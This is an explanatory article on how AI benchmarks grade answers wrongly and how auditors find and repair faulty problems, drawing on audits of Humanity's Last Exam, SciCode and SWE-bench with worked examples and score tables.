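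OpenAI's guidelines told problem writers to keep human and model grading within half a point of each other overall. This was a target, and Wang and colleagues don't report a measured rate of agreement between GPT-5 and human graders. Half a point can also turn a success into a failure, as when a human would give a response 7 points and the judge gives it 6.5. With many responses close to 7, a judge could stay within the target and still shift a model's benchmark score considerably.

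The judge is also instructed to follow the rubric even if it disagrees with it. This keeps grading consistent, but any mistake in the rubric counts against every model that gets the science right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are less objective than checking a single expression, and they expect the best achievable score to be lower on the research problems than on the olympiad ones. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems, and this gap may therefore reflect the grading as well as the difficulty.

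GPT-5 was the judge, so it also graded its own answers. It tied with the newer GPT-5.2 on the research problems and beat GPT-5.1, which surprised Wang and colleagues. GPT-5 may have given higher grades to answers written in its own style. Chance could also explain the result, and a second judge from another company would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Signs of a grading fault

Someone running a benchmark can find many grading faults without solving the problems. One sign of a fault is that every model gives the same answer to a problem and is marked wrong. Qiu and colleagues found such a case in OlympiadBench, an older collection of competition problems. The task was to find how the power radiated by a circling charged particle depends on its acceleration $a$, its charge $q$, the speed of light $c$ and the constant $\varepsilon_0$. The models mostly gave the correct $Kq^2a^2/(\varepsilon_0c^3)$,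 where $K$ is a constant. But the stored answer was $a^\alpha q^\beta c^\gamma \varepsilon_0^\delta$, the first line of the solution, with the exponents still unknown. This is strictly a benchmark error, but from the outside it looks the same as a grader error. When models fail a problem with many different answers, it is more likely that the problem is just hard.

Another sign of a grading mistake is a rejected answer in an unusual form. A quick test is to replace the symbols with numbers. Setting $P = 1$ in the rope problem gives 0.1361 for both answers, which would have exposed the mistake. Qiu and colleagues also noticed that some models' scores on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, depended on details such as whether the answers included units. After they corrected the format, the strongest models' answers were all correct.

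Rejected answers that report missing information are also worth checking. Omni-MATH contains 61 problems that came with a picture in the original contest. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it couldn't solve the problem without the picture, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that it was right. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

The clearest warning of a grading problem is a large change in the score under a second grader. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% when Ansari and colleagues regraded it on 56 CritPt problems, before repairing any of them, compared with the 32.3% reported for all 70. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. But the physicists graded against their own answers, so part of the gap could come from errors in the official answers, which only CritPt's makers can check.

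When a rule-based grader rejects correct answers, it often helps to send only the rejected answers to a language model for a second opinion. Huang and colleagues found that this recovered about 3 points' worth of correct answers, while over 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. When a model is the judge, a person should also read some of the answers it accepts. When CFE-Bench's judge compared full solutions, about two-thirds of its mistakes were wrong answers it accepted.

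## Auditing a released benchmark

Users of a benchmark can find problems to check by looking for answers that a grader rejected for their odd form, but someone still has to work through each problem to find out what went wrong. Auditors do this after release, when people are already drawing conclusions from the published scores. Three groups have done large audits of Humanity's Last Exam, and their estimates of the faulty share range from about 15% to more than a quarter. The estimates differ mainly because the groups checked different problems, defined faults differently and gave different people the final decision.

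### Choosing which problems to check

Auditors can estimate how much of a benchmark is faulty by checking a random sample. If they want to repair it, they have to find the individual faults. Reading every problem takes a lot of work, so they can start with the problems that a strong model fails.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 problems, 200 of them faulty, and a model solves 90% of the sound ones and matches the stored answer on 10% of the faulty ones. The model is marked wrong on 80 sound problems and 180 faulty ones. An auditor who reads only those 260 problems finds 90% of the faulty ones by reading about a quarter of the benchmark.

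The other 20 faults stay in the benchmark, and each one adds an undeserved point to the model's score. Contamination leaves more faults undetected. If the model was trained on the answer key and matches 80% of the faulty answers, only 40 of the 200 faults appear among its failures. Pooling the failures of several models helps, because a fault is then missed only if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

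Reading only the failures can also push the corrected score too high. Suppose strict auditors throw out a fifth of the sound problems they read because the wording seems doubtful. If they read all 1,000 problems, they throw out solved and unsolved ones at the same rate, and the model's score on the rest is still 90%. If they read only the failures, they throw out 16 of the model's 80 real errors and none of its successes, and the score rises to 92%. The auditors can guard against this by mixing in a random sample of problems that the model passed, without knowing which ones it passed.

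Auditing only the problems a model gets wrong covers fewer problems as models improve. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got 98% on TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level physics problems. An audit of its failures on that set would cover one problem.

### Checking the statement, the answer and the solution

The most thorough audit of Humanity's Last Exam comes from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each problem into its statement, reference answer and written solution, and judges each part valid, invalid or uncertain. A statement is valid if it is consistent and gives enough information to determine the answer, apart from conventions standard in the field. An answer is valid if it is correct for that statement, including its units. Graders don't look at the written solution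 when they score a model, but a gap in it is a good reason to distrust the reference answer.

Auditors need a separate verdict for each kind of fault because different faults need different repairs. In one chemistry problem, three copies of a protein and three of a lipid had to add up to a measured mass, but the problem statement gave the wrong molecular masses, so no solution existed and the auditors had to change the statement. With the corrected masses, the total is 101,553 daltons and each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which fits cardiolipin.

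In a physics problem about excitons (electrons bound to the positively charged "holes" they leave behind), the fault was in the solution and the answer. The solution had confused three different energies and arrived at a negative value for the Rydberg energy $Ry^*$, which sets the scale of the binding and has to be positive. The corrected values fit the standard formula for a two-dimensional material,

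$$E_b(n) = \frac{Ry^*}{(n-\tfrac12)^2}$$

If the lowest level ($n=1$) has a binding energy of 2 eV, then $Ry^* = 0.5$ eV and the third level is bound by 0.08 eV.

Auditors can sometimes catch a wrong answer without redoing the derivation. One algebraic geometry problem asked for the dimension of a space as a function of $n$. Zhai and colleagues computed it for small $n$, and the stored formula didn't match. The correct formula is $n(n+1)/2$.

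### Repairing, removing or marking as uncertain

Repairing a faulty problem risks introducing a new error. Removing it avoids that risk but reduces the benchmark's coverage, usually in the subjects where problems are hardest to write. Zhai and colleagues allowed a repair only if the problem still tested what its author intended. Two outside teams of experts worked separately, fixing the statement first, then the solution, then the answer, since each depends on the one before. Models could also propose repairs. In-house experts then chose a version or combined several, changing as little as possible.

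Some problems fit neither option because the auditors can't establish whether they are sound. Zhai and colleagues labelled these uncertain if settling them would take unusual assumptions, an outside authority or expertise the team lacked, or if experts still disagreed. They certified a problem only when they had positive evidence that it was sound, so a problem with no known fault could still be labelled uncertain. This is the right default for a benchmark, because a faulty problem distorts the scores, while leaving out a sound one only makes the test a little smaller.

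One repair by Zhai and colleagues shows how hard the choice can be. The problem was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model propose words that a "target" model accepts or rejects. It asked what acceptance rate to expect when the same model is used in both roles as a sanity check. The stored answer was slightly less than 1, because the two roles use different routines on the graphics chip, which round numbers differently. The repair changed it to exactly 1, the algorithm's theoretical rate.

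Both answers are defensible. An engineer who ran the check could well see a rate just under 1, and the author may have been asking about that. Rewording the statement to say whether rounding counts would have been safer than reversing the answer.

Auditors should record every decision. For each revised problem, HLE-Verified records which of the three parts changed, the type of defect (from a list of 19) and a short note on the decision. It labels each uncertain problem with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it. Later auditors can then dispute a single change without starting again. The repaired benchmark also needs a version number, because scores from before and after the repair aren't comparable. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath, for example, changed or removed 42% of the problems.

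### FutureHouse and the chemistry and biology answers

FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors in the chemistry and biology problems in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on them. In July 2025 it published an audit of the text-only problems. Experts in the two fields, helped by the lab's own search tools, compared each reference answer and its written solution with published research. For 29 ± 3.7% of the problems, they found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted the answer. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

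One problem asks how long a single-dose ampule, a sealed glass container that a pharmacist snaps open, may be used after it is opened in a sterile environment. The benchmark's answer is one hour, and its solution cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, the standard for preparing sterile drugs. FutureHouse concluded, and an independent expert agreed, that the chapter's one-hour limit covers single-dose vials and that the contents of an ampule have to be used immediately.

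FutureHouse also found a likely source for the mistake, a slide on a California government website that is easy to misread as setting a one-hour limit for ampules. AI research tools often find the same slide and repeat the benchmark's answer. An automated search could have confirmed the wrong answer, and someone had to read the chapter itself to catch the error.

The evidence in another case is weaker. The problem asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, and the stored answer is nectar. FutureHouse found a study of stomach contents that reported aphids and occasionally pollen, and a review that described nectar feeding in related insects, but no record of it in snakeflies. The problem's author wrote that several papers report snakeflies eating nectar. Those papers may exist even though FutureHouse didn't find them, so "uncertain" would be a better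 label than "wrong". The 29% would fall if many of the disputed problems were like this one.

### The makers' own check

Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health problems. Experts disputed about 18% of the problems when a panel heard the author's side, and 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a problem as disputed. Phan and colleagues considered the one-reviewer rule close to FutureHouse's method, so the counting rule accounts for 7 of the 11 points between the two audits. The other 4 points are about the size of FutureHouse's stated margin of error, and the two groups also checked somewhat different sets of problems.

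Neither group was neutral. The makers had a benchmark to defend, and FutureHouse builds agents that lose points when the answer key is wrong.

A panel gives a better estimate of how often the stored answers are wrong, because it corrects the reviewers' mistakes. Whoever wrote the snakefly problem, for example, could have shown the panel the papers. The stricter rule makes more sense for deciding whether to keep a problem. If a competent reviewer reads the literature and reaches a different answer, a model that does the same will be marked wrong, and the benchmark doesn't need that problem.

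### HLE-Verified: 668, 1,143 and 689

In the first stage of their February 2026 audit, Zhai and colleagues had outside experts judge all 2,500 problems and had several strong models attempt each problem eight times. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and kept 668 problems unchanged. In the repair stage, the teams revised 1,143 problems, certified the new versions, and left the remaining 689 classified as uncertain.

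They then ran models five times on each text-only problem, both before and after the changes. The table shows accuracy for five of the models. "Revised problems" are those whose statement or reference answer changed.

| Model | All problems, original | All problems, after audit | Revised problems, original | Revised problems, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
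| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points overall, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a little more. On the problems that had been faulty, the models gained 30 to 40 points. The ranking of these five models didn't change.

Zhai and colleagues revised 1,143 problems, or 46% of Humanity's Last Exam, but the share with wrong answers was smaller because they also corrected written solutions. A problem with a sound statement and a correct answer counts as revised if its solution skipped a step, and fixing that step can't change any model's score. Among the problems that didn't pass the first stage, about half of the reference answers were valid, while invalid solutions outnumbered valid ones.

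The scores give a rough idea of how many revisions could affect grading. If only the problems with a new statement or answer change the overall score, those problems' share of the benchmark is the overall gain divided by the gain on them. For GPT-5.2 that is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%. The share is also 26% for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and both Claude models tested, and 24% and 29% for two others. If the problems with images are similar, about 650 of the 2,500 problems had a fault in the statement or answer, and nearly 500 of the 1,143 revisions would have changed only the solution.

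Not all of the 650 have wrong answers. Some have faulty notation in the statement, which accounted for 95% of the statement defects in computer science. The 689 uncertain problems surely include more faults, and they are concentrated in certain fields. Among the physics problems that failed the first stage, the auditors could confirm only 30% of the statements as valid and marked most of the rest uncertain. Physicists were better able to settle such cases, and when Ansari and colleagues reviewed answers marked wrong, they traced most of those marks to faulty problems or grading.

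The repaired problems were also easier. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 solved about 52% of them and about 40% of the problems whose statement and answer stayed the same. For Grok 4.1, the figures are about 43% and 24%. The model filter explains part of this, since it let in easy problems if their stored answers were wrong. Once auditors corrected the answers, any good model could solve some of these problems.

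Scores may also have risen because the repaired key favors answers that models already give. Models proposed some of the repairs after being given other models' answers, and if the experts tended to accept answers that many models agreed on, scores would rise for that reason alone. Zhai and colleagues treated agreement between models only as a clue and left the decision to experts. Even so, it would be useful to have experts who had never seen the models' answers check the repaired problems, even if they checked only a hundred.

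### How well AI auditors find known defects

In May 2025, models were poor at finding mistakes in scientific work. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested them on errors in published papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it flagged matched a known one. Models rarely found the same errors again when they repeated the task.

Newer models do much better, at least on benchmarks that consist of several files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that audits tasks in which a model has to write and run a program. A language model reads the instructions, reference program, scoring script and environment setup, and looks for contradictions among them. It reports each suspected defect with its evidence, a severity rating and a confidence score.

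An audit of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed, although annotators and subject experts had reviewed the tasks several times. Some of these defects would cause a model that followed the instructions to fail. One task required the model to analyze a heart recording in a file called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference program read a different file, recorded at 100 hertz. Another required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the scoring script searched the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet".

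These 12 confirmed defects can't be used to estimate how many defects BenchGuard misses, because the auditing process itself found them. To measure this, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench that experts had already re-reviewed independently. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 issues. Five models audited all 50 tasks.

| Auditing model | Expert-found issues matched (of 24) | Total flags |
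|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 |
| Any of the five | 20 | 383 |

Together, the five models found 20 of the 24 issues, but no single model found much more than half, so running several is well worth the small extra cost. The whole run cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. The models came close on three more issues and all missed the last, an ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio". All four involved conventions of the field. The models are good at noticing that two files disagree, but weaker when it takes a specialist to recognize that a term has two meanings. That kind of ambiguity is the typical fault in a short physics or chemistry problem, which has no second file to compare. The same method would therefore probably find a smaller share of the issues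 in Humanity's Last Exam.

In one task, the expert reviewers missed a problem that all five models flagged. The reference program dropped two samples, but the instructions didn't mention this, so a model that analyzed all the data would get a different result. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the program knew why those samples had to be dropped and no longer saw dropping them as a choice.

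For 24 known issues, the five models produced 383 flags, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to go through the 272 that matched no expert finding, or about 13 seconds each. That is long enough to sort flags into trivial and serious, but not to settle a scientific question. Most of the 272 were warnings about scoring, debatable choices of method or minor points of clarity. The 24 strongest fell into five distinct groups of inconsistencies.

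For problems with a single stored answer, a model's confidence can also guide an audit, and confident answers that the grader rejects are a good place for an expert to start. The model never sees the key, so when the reference answer is wrong, the model can be confident, correct and marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues asked the models how sure they were of each answer. On the revised problems, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and marks on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. Confidence is less useful for finding faulty problem statements, because repairing them raised average confidence by only 2 to 11 points, too little to pick out individual problems.

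### Flags that nobody reviewed

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced in a widely shared post on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in an audit of 50,000 published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) traces the 872 flags to a closer check of 659 papers. The 50,000 papers had gone through only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little.

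Durrett, a computer scientist, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few flags on papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on why heavier galaxies contain more heavy elements. Claude had objected that the paper's simulations agree with observations only if one mixes different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it. Claude's "correct" version relied heavily on one calibration that specialists generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he had co-written one of the studies that the analysis listed as critical of it.

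Torrey checked too few of the 872 flags to show what share are wrong. Nobody else knows that share either, yet the post presented 872 as a count of errors.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports a much better experience with the same kind of tool, which he used to check a few dozen papers in his own research areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a paper he had co-written in 2023, where the proof of a theorem described certain functions incorrectly. He had wondered about that calculation for some time.

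Mathematics suits this method because a reader can settle whether a proof step follows without weighing observations. Castillo-Ramirez also knew the subject and had only five flags to check. An auditor facing hundreds of flags on a science benchmark is closer to the astrophysics case. Deleting every flagged problem removes some sound ones too, so the "corrected" score depends on the AI's mistakes as well as those of the benchmark's authors. A published audit should therefore give the number of flags, the number that experts examined and the number they upheld.

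### When the audit itself has a bug

An audit is also software, and its faults can change the result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded everything that went wrong in one of their own audits, which tested five safety benchmarks on two small open models by slightly rewriting the problems. A model's score should hold steady when only the wording changes and, on most such tests, change when the meaning does.

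They ran into five kinds of failure:

- Some edits never reached the model. The program wrote them to a field that the scoring code didn't read, so for two benchmarks every edited prompt of one type was identical to the original. The models looked perfectly robust to a change they had never seen.
- A program that extracted answers from free text could read only 44% of one model's responses on one benchmark. It counted the other 56% as wrong.
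- The scoring sometimes departed from the benchmark's own rules. For example, one loader always listed the correct options first, which favors a model with a habit of choosing early options.
- The uncertainty estimates ignored the link between each problem and its edited versions, which made the margins too wide.
- One summary number rewarded models for reacting when the meaning changed, but one of the benchmarks tests whether a fair model stays the same.

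Li and colleagues introduced one of the scoring bugs while fixing another fault. The new code retrieved only the model's most probable next words. If none of the possible answers was among them, all the answers got the same score, and the measured effect of every edit was exactly zero. The summary numbers didn't reveal this, and Li and colleagues noticed it only when they looked at the raw probabilities after a rerun.

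This study was small, with 200 problems per benchmark, and its audit was a different kind from the expert reviews of Humanity's Last Exam, but the same sorts of accident could easily happen in those reviews. A corrected answer might go into the published spreadsheet but not into the file that the grader reads, or a repaired formula might lose a minus sign. Auditors can catch much of this by rerunning a model on the problems they didn't touch, where the score should stay the same apart from chance.

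Auditors can also plant errors, for example by changing 50 correct answers in a copy of the benchmark, and count how many the reviewers notice. Epoch AI might have sooner revised its early estimate that 5% of FrontierMath was faulty if such a test had shown how many faults its reviewers were missing. But auditors can plant only the kinds of errors they think of, so a reviewer who catches every flipped sign may still overlook an unstated convention.

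## Code problems and the tests that grade them

When the answer to a problem is a computer program, auditors have to check the tests as well as the problem and its stored answer. Two correct programs can look very different, so graders run each program and compare its output with the expected output. The expected output usually comes from the author's own program, so a correct program can fail because of a choice the author made but didn't mention.

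### A specification, a hidden output and a tolerance

A scientific programming problem begins with a *specification* of what to compute, what inputs the program will receive and what it should return. The grader runs the submitted program on chosen inputs and compares each result with a *reference output* that the solver never sees.

Computers round numbers, so two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit. The grader therefore allows a tolerance. Many tests use a function from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, that accepts an output $a$ for a reference output $b$ if

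$$|a-b| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\times|b|$$

By default, the absolute tolerance (atol) is $10^{-8}$ and the relative tolerance (rtol) is $10^{-5}$.

These defaults don't suit every quantity. In one problem, programs had to compute the light absorption of a semiconductor alloy. Two of the three reference outputs were zero and the third was around $10^{-27}$, far below the absolute tolerance, so a program that always returned 0 passed. More often, the tests are too strict and reject programs that meet the specification.

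### How SciCode chains its steps

The absorption problem comes from SciCode, a benchmark of research programming in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) built it mainly from scripts that scientists had written for their own work. Many of the scripts had been used in published research, but few were public, so models were less likely to have trained on them.

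SciCode has 80 problems divided into 338 steps. Fifteen problems come with public solutions for people developing models, and the other 65 form the test. Each step asks for one function, and later steps build on earlier ones. Half of the problems have three steps or fewer, and the longest has 15. A model solves a problem only if it passes every step.

Some tests check a program's output against an established scientific result instead of the output of the author's program. In a problem about a simple model of a magnet, for example, the program has to find the known temperature at which the magnetism disappears.

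The review was more thorough than most. At least two scientists from the same field checked each problem's statement, reference program and tests. A scientist from another field then looked for missing information, such as undefined constants. GPT-4 then attempted the steps, and the scientists used its mistakes to find weak tests and ambiguous wording.

In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the ten models, passing 26.0% of the steps and solving 4.6% of the problems (3 of 65). Tian and colleagues also offered an easier version in which each step comes with *background*, a passage by the scientists explaining the relevant theory. On that version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 12.3% of the problems.

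### 263 defects in 65 problems

By July 2026, the best models were passing about 60% of SciCode's steps, and progress had stalled. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 56%, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.5. In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) traced much of this plateau to faults in the benchmark.

For each of the 65 test problems, a specialist ran the reference program against its own tests, looked for defects and fixed them. A second specialist then tried to reproduce each defect and refute the fix. The specialists found 263 defects. Hu and colleagues dropped one problem, about focusing a laser beam, because it had no unique answer and could not be repaired. That left 64 problems with 287 steps and 262 defects.

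Of these defects, 192 could cause the grader to reject a correct program. They affected 155 of the 287 steps (54%) and 58 of the 64 problems (91%). Another 62 had no effect on grading, and 8 made the tests too lenient.

Hu and colleagues judged that 150 of the 192 harmful defects (78%) were visible only to someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics. The table shows the defects of this kind, including the few that were harmless.

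| Type of specialist defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | 77 | Whether to number the parts of a quantum system from 0 or 1 |
| Wrong formula, sign or label | 33 | The payoff of a put option in a problem about call options |
| Dependence on one random sequence | 22 | The exact final state of a simulated magnet |
| Test that can't separate right from wrong | 14 | The absorption test that accepted 0 |
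| Tolerance too tight | 13 | A total that had to stay constant to one part in a million over 100,000 steps |
| Statement and reference output disagree | 9 | A filter that the statement says excludes its boundary, but whose reference output includes it |
| Reference output that nobody can reproduce | 9 | The result of a calculation that stopped before it settled |

The largest group involves conventions. One problem asks for a QR factorization, which writes a matrix as the product of a matrix $Q$, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a matrix $R$ with zeros below the diagonal. The Householder method computes it with a series of reflections, each of which produces the zeros in one column. A matrix with three rows and three columns needs only two reflections. A third would only flip the signs of the last diagonal entry of $R$ and the last column of $Q$, leaving the product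 unchanged.

The problem statement didn't say whether to do the third reflection, but the reference program did it. A solver who stopped after two got 1.498 in the corner of $R$ instead of −1.498 and failed the test, although both factorizations are correct.

In another problem, the reference formula was wrong. The task was to compute how the description of a wave changes when the coordinate axes rotate. A rotation can't change the wave's overall size, so the matrix of coefficients has to be *unitary*, or size-preserving. The formula in the problem's background had −2 where it should have had +2, so the matrix wasn't unitary. The reference outputs came from the same formula, so the grader failed every program that got the physics right.

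This error shows why running a reference program against its own tests isn't enough. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that SciCode's reference programs passed on all but two of the 50 development steps. But a reference program with a sign error will also pass if the tests' expected outputs came from that program.

Some problems use random numbers, including one that simulates a helium atom by diffusion Monte Carlo, a method that moves many random "walkers" and averages over them to find the atom's energy. The original tests fixed the random number generator's starting point and compared the whole sequence of energies with the reference. A program that drew its random numbers in a different order would fail because its sequence would differ, even though its average would be the same. The new test checks only that the average is within 0.05 hartrees (the atomic unit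 of energy) of the true value, −2.9037.

The band may be a little too wide. It includes about −2.862, the result of the Hartree–Fock approximation, which neglects part of the way the two electrons avoid each other. A program with a modest error in the physics might therefore pass.

A fourth problem, about electrons in a layered material, required a numerical result to match a formula to within one part in $10^{15}$. Computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so the test allowed only a few rounding errors in the last digit. A correct calculation with the test's 101-by-101 matrix is typically off by about one part in $10^{13}$ because rounding errors accumulate. Hu and colleagues loosened the tolerance to one part in $10^8$.

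Some tests reject a more accurate answer than their own. One step asks for the lowest energy of a vibrating particle, which is exactly 1 in the problem's units. The reference program tried a grid of energies and stored 1.0289, the first one past the target. A solver who refined the estimate to 1.0000 was marked wrong.

The remaining 85 defects could be found without specialist knowledge. They include typing errors, references to steps whose numbers had disappeared, and a Planck constant printed as "times $10^{-34}$" without its leading digits. Many probably arose after the scientists had reviewed the problems, when the authors converted them into data files.

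### Why a few bad steps sink whole problems

Suppose a problem has five steps and a model has a 95% chance of passing each step whose tests are sound. If all the tests are sound, the model solves the problem with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%. If one step in ten has tests that reject all correct programs, the chance of passing a random step falls to $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, and the chance of solving the problem falls to $0.855^5$, or 46%. The same defects lower the score by 9.5 points when it counts steps and by 32 points when it counts whole problems.

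The odds are even worse for longer problems. If one step in ten is bad, a perfect model would have only a 21% chance ($0.9^{15}$) of getting through 15 steps.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the steps as independent, when failures tend to cluster in the same problems. Claude Fable 5 passed 89.5% of the corrected steps. With about 4.5 steps per problem, it would have solved 61% of the problems if the steps were independent, but it solved 81%.

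### Scores before and after the corrections

Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions of the same 64 problems, with the background included. Most scores come from a single run.

| Model | Steps, original | Steps, corrected | Problems, original | Problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
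| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% | 92.0% | 18.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2% | 17.2% | 78.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9% | 91.3% | 23.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
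| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

The corrections also changed the ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most problems on the original benchmark but came sixth on the corrected one. Ranked by steps solved, Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grew from two problems to eight. The original ranking was weakly supported, though, because Seed 2.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.5, 17 problems to 13, could easily be chance. Chance is less of a problem in the middle of the corrected ranking, but the benchmark is already close to saturation at the top, where GPT-5.6-Sol missed only 5 of 64 problems.

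Some of the gain comes from fixing the tests and some from fixing the text the models read. To separate the two, Hu and colleagues used the corrected tests to regrade the programs that models had written for the original benchmark. The number of steps GPT-5.5 passed rose from 160 to 200. When GPT-5.5 wrote new programs from the corrected text, it passed 273. The corrected tests therefore account for about a third of its gain, and for 20–27% of the gain for the other models with this comparison. These shares are slightly too low, because some corrections changed a function's inputs or outputs, so old programs could no longer run as intended.

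Most of the improvement therefore comes from telling the models more. Hu and colleagues argue that they added only what a well-posed problem needs and that the science is as hard as before. This is clearly true of the Householder problem, where nobody could have deduced the author's choice, but less clear for some other problems. One simulation problem asked for a "corrected" energy without giving the formula for the correction, which accounts for forces between distant particles. Including the formula removes an ambiguity, but it also gives the models part of what a specialist would be expected to work out. This may make the corrected score somewhat too high, though it is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 56% to 95%.

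The grading software can also cause failures that have nothing to do with the program. One of the two setups that Hu and colleagues used lacked a plotting library. One problem loaded this library at the start, so every program for it crashed on that setup. They ran each program on both setups and accepted a pass on either, which added 7 to 9 passing steps for each of the four models they checked. They did this for both versions of the benchmark, so it doesn't explain the gains.

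The main weakness of the audit is that Hu and colleagues reviewed their own corrections. The second specialist on each problem confirmed or rejected the first one's findings instead of starting from scratch, so the audit doesn't show how often two independent reviewers would agree. Hu and colleagues compiled 153 of the 262 defects by comparing the corrected files with the originals and having experts confirm each difference, so the total depends partly on how they divided up their edits. The scores are easier to check because Hu and colleagues published the corrected problems, the grading code and the reason for every change.

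### What models still miss without the background

With the background, the best models make few errors. Tian and colleagues considered the version without it more realistic, because scientists who ask a model for help rarely write out the theory first. Hu and colleagues ran five of the models on the corrected benchmark without the background. The table gives each model's score and how many points it lost.

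| Model | Steps passed | Points lost on steps | Problems solved | Points lost on problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 12.5 | 65.6% | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | 16.7 | 51.6% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 10.4 | 57.8% | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | 22.1 | 46.4% | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | 20.9 | 40.6% | 28.2 |

Hu and colleagues examined 31 steps that at least two of the first three models passed with the background and failed without it. Some failures came from long derivations. One problem, about tiny particles held by laser beams, required combining several forces into one description of the particles' motion. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the laser trap, GPT-5.5 left out a shift in the vibration frequencies, and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted the trap stiffness twice.

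Another problem specified an unusual form of an equation for fluid-like transport, but all three models used the textbook form. This may worry users more than a gap in knowledge would, because the program runs and looks right, and only someone who compares it with the request will notice that it solves a different problem.

Other failures were smaller. When light bounces straight back from a material, its momentum changes by twice the original value, but the models left out the factor of two. In a simulation of particles at constant temperature, they chose the right method but made bookkeeping mistakes, such as halving a time step twice.

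Part of the drop may come from the problems rather than the models. The original Householder problem left its convention out of the background text, and Hu and colleagues' log locates the defect there. If the correction was also made there, a model without the background would still have to guess the convention. Scores without the background therefore probably understate the models' ability a little.

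### Tests taken from public repositories

Software engineering benchmarks have a similar problem with hidden requirements, but for a different reason. SWE-bench grades a model with the tests that came with each public code change. The programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix that they already had.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, which led to the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of those 500 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

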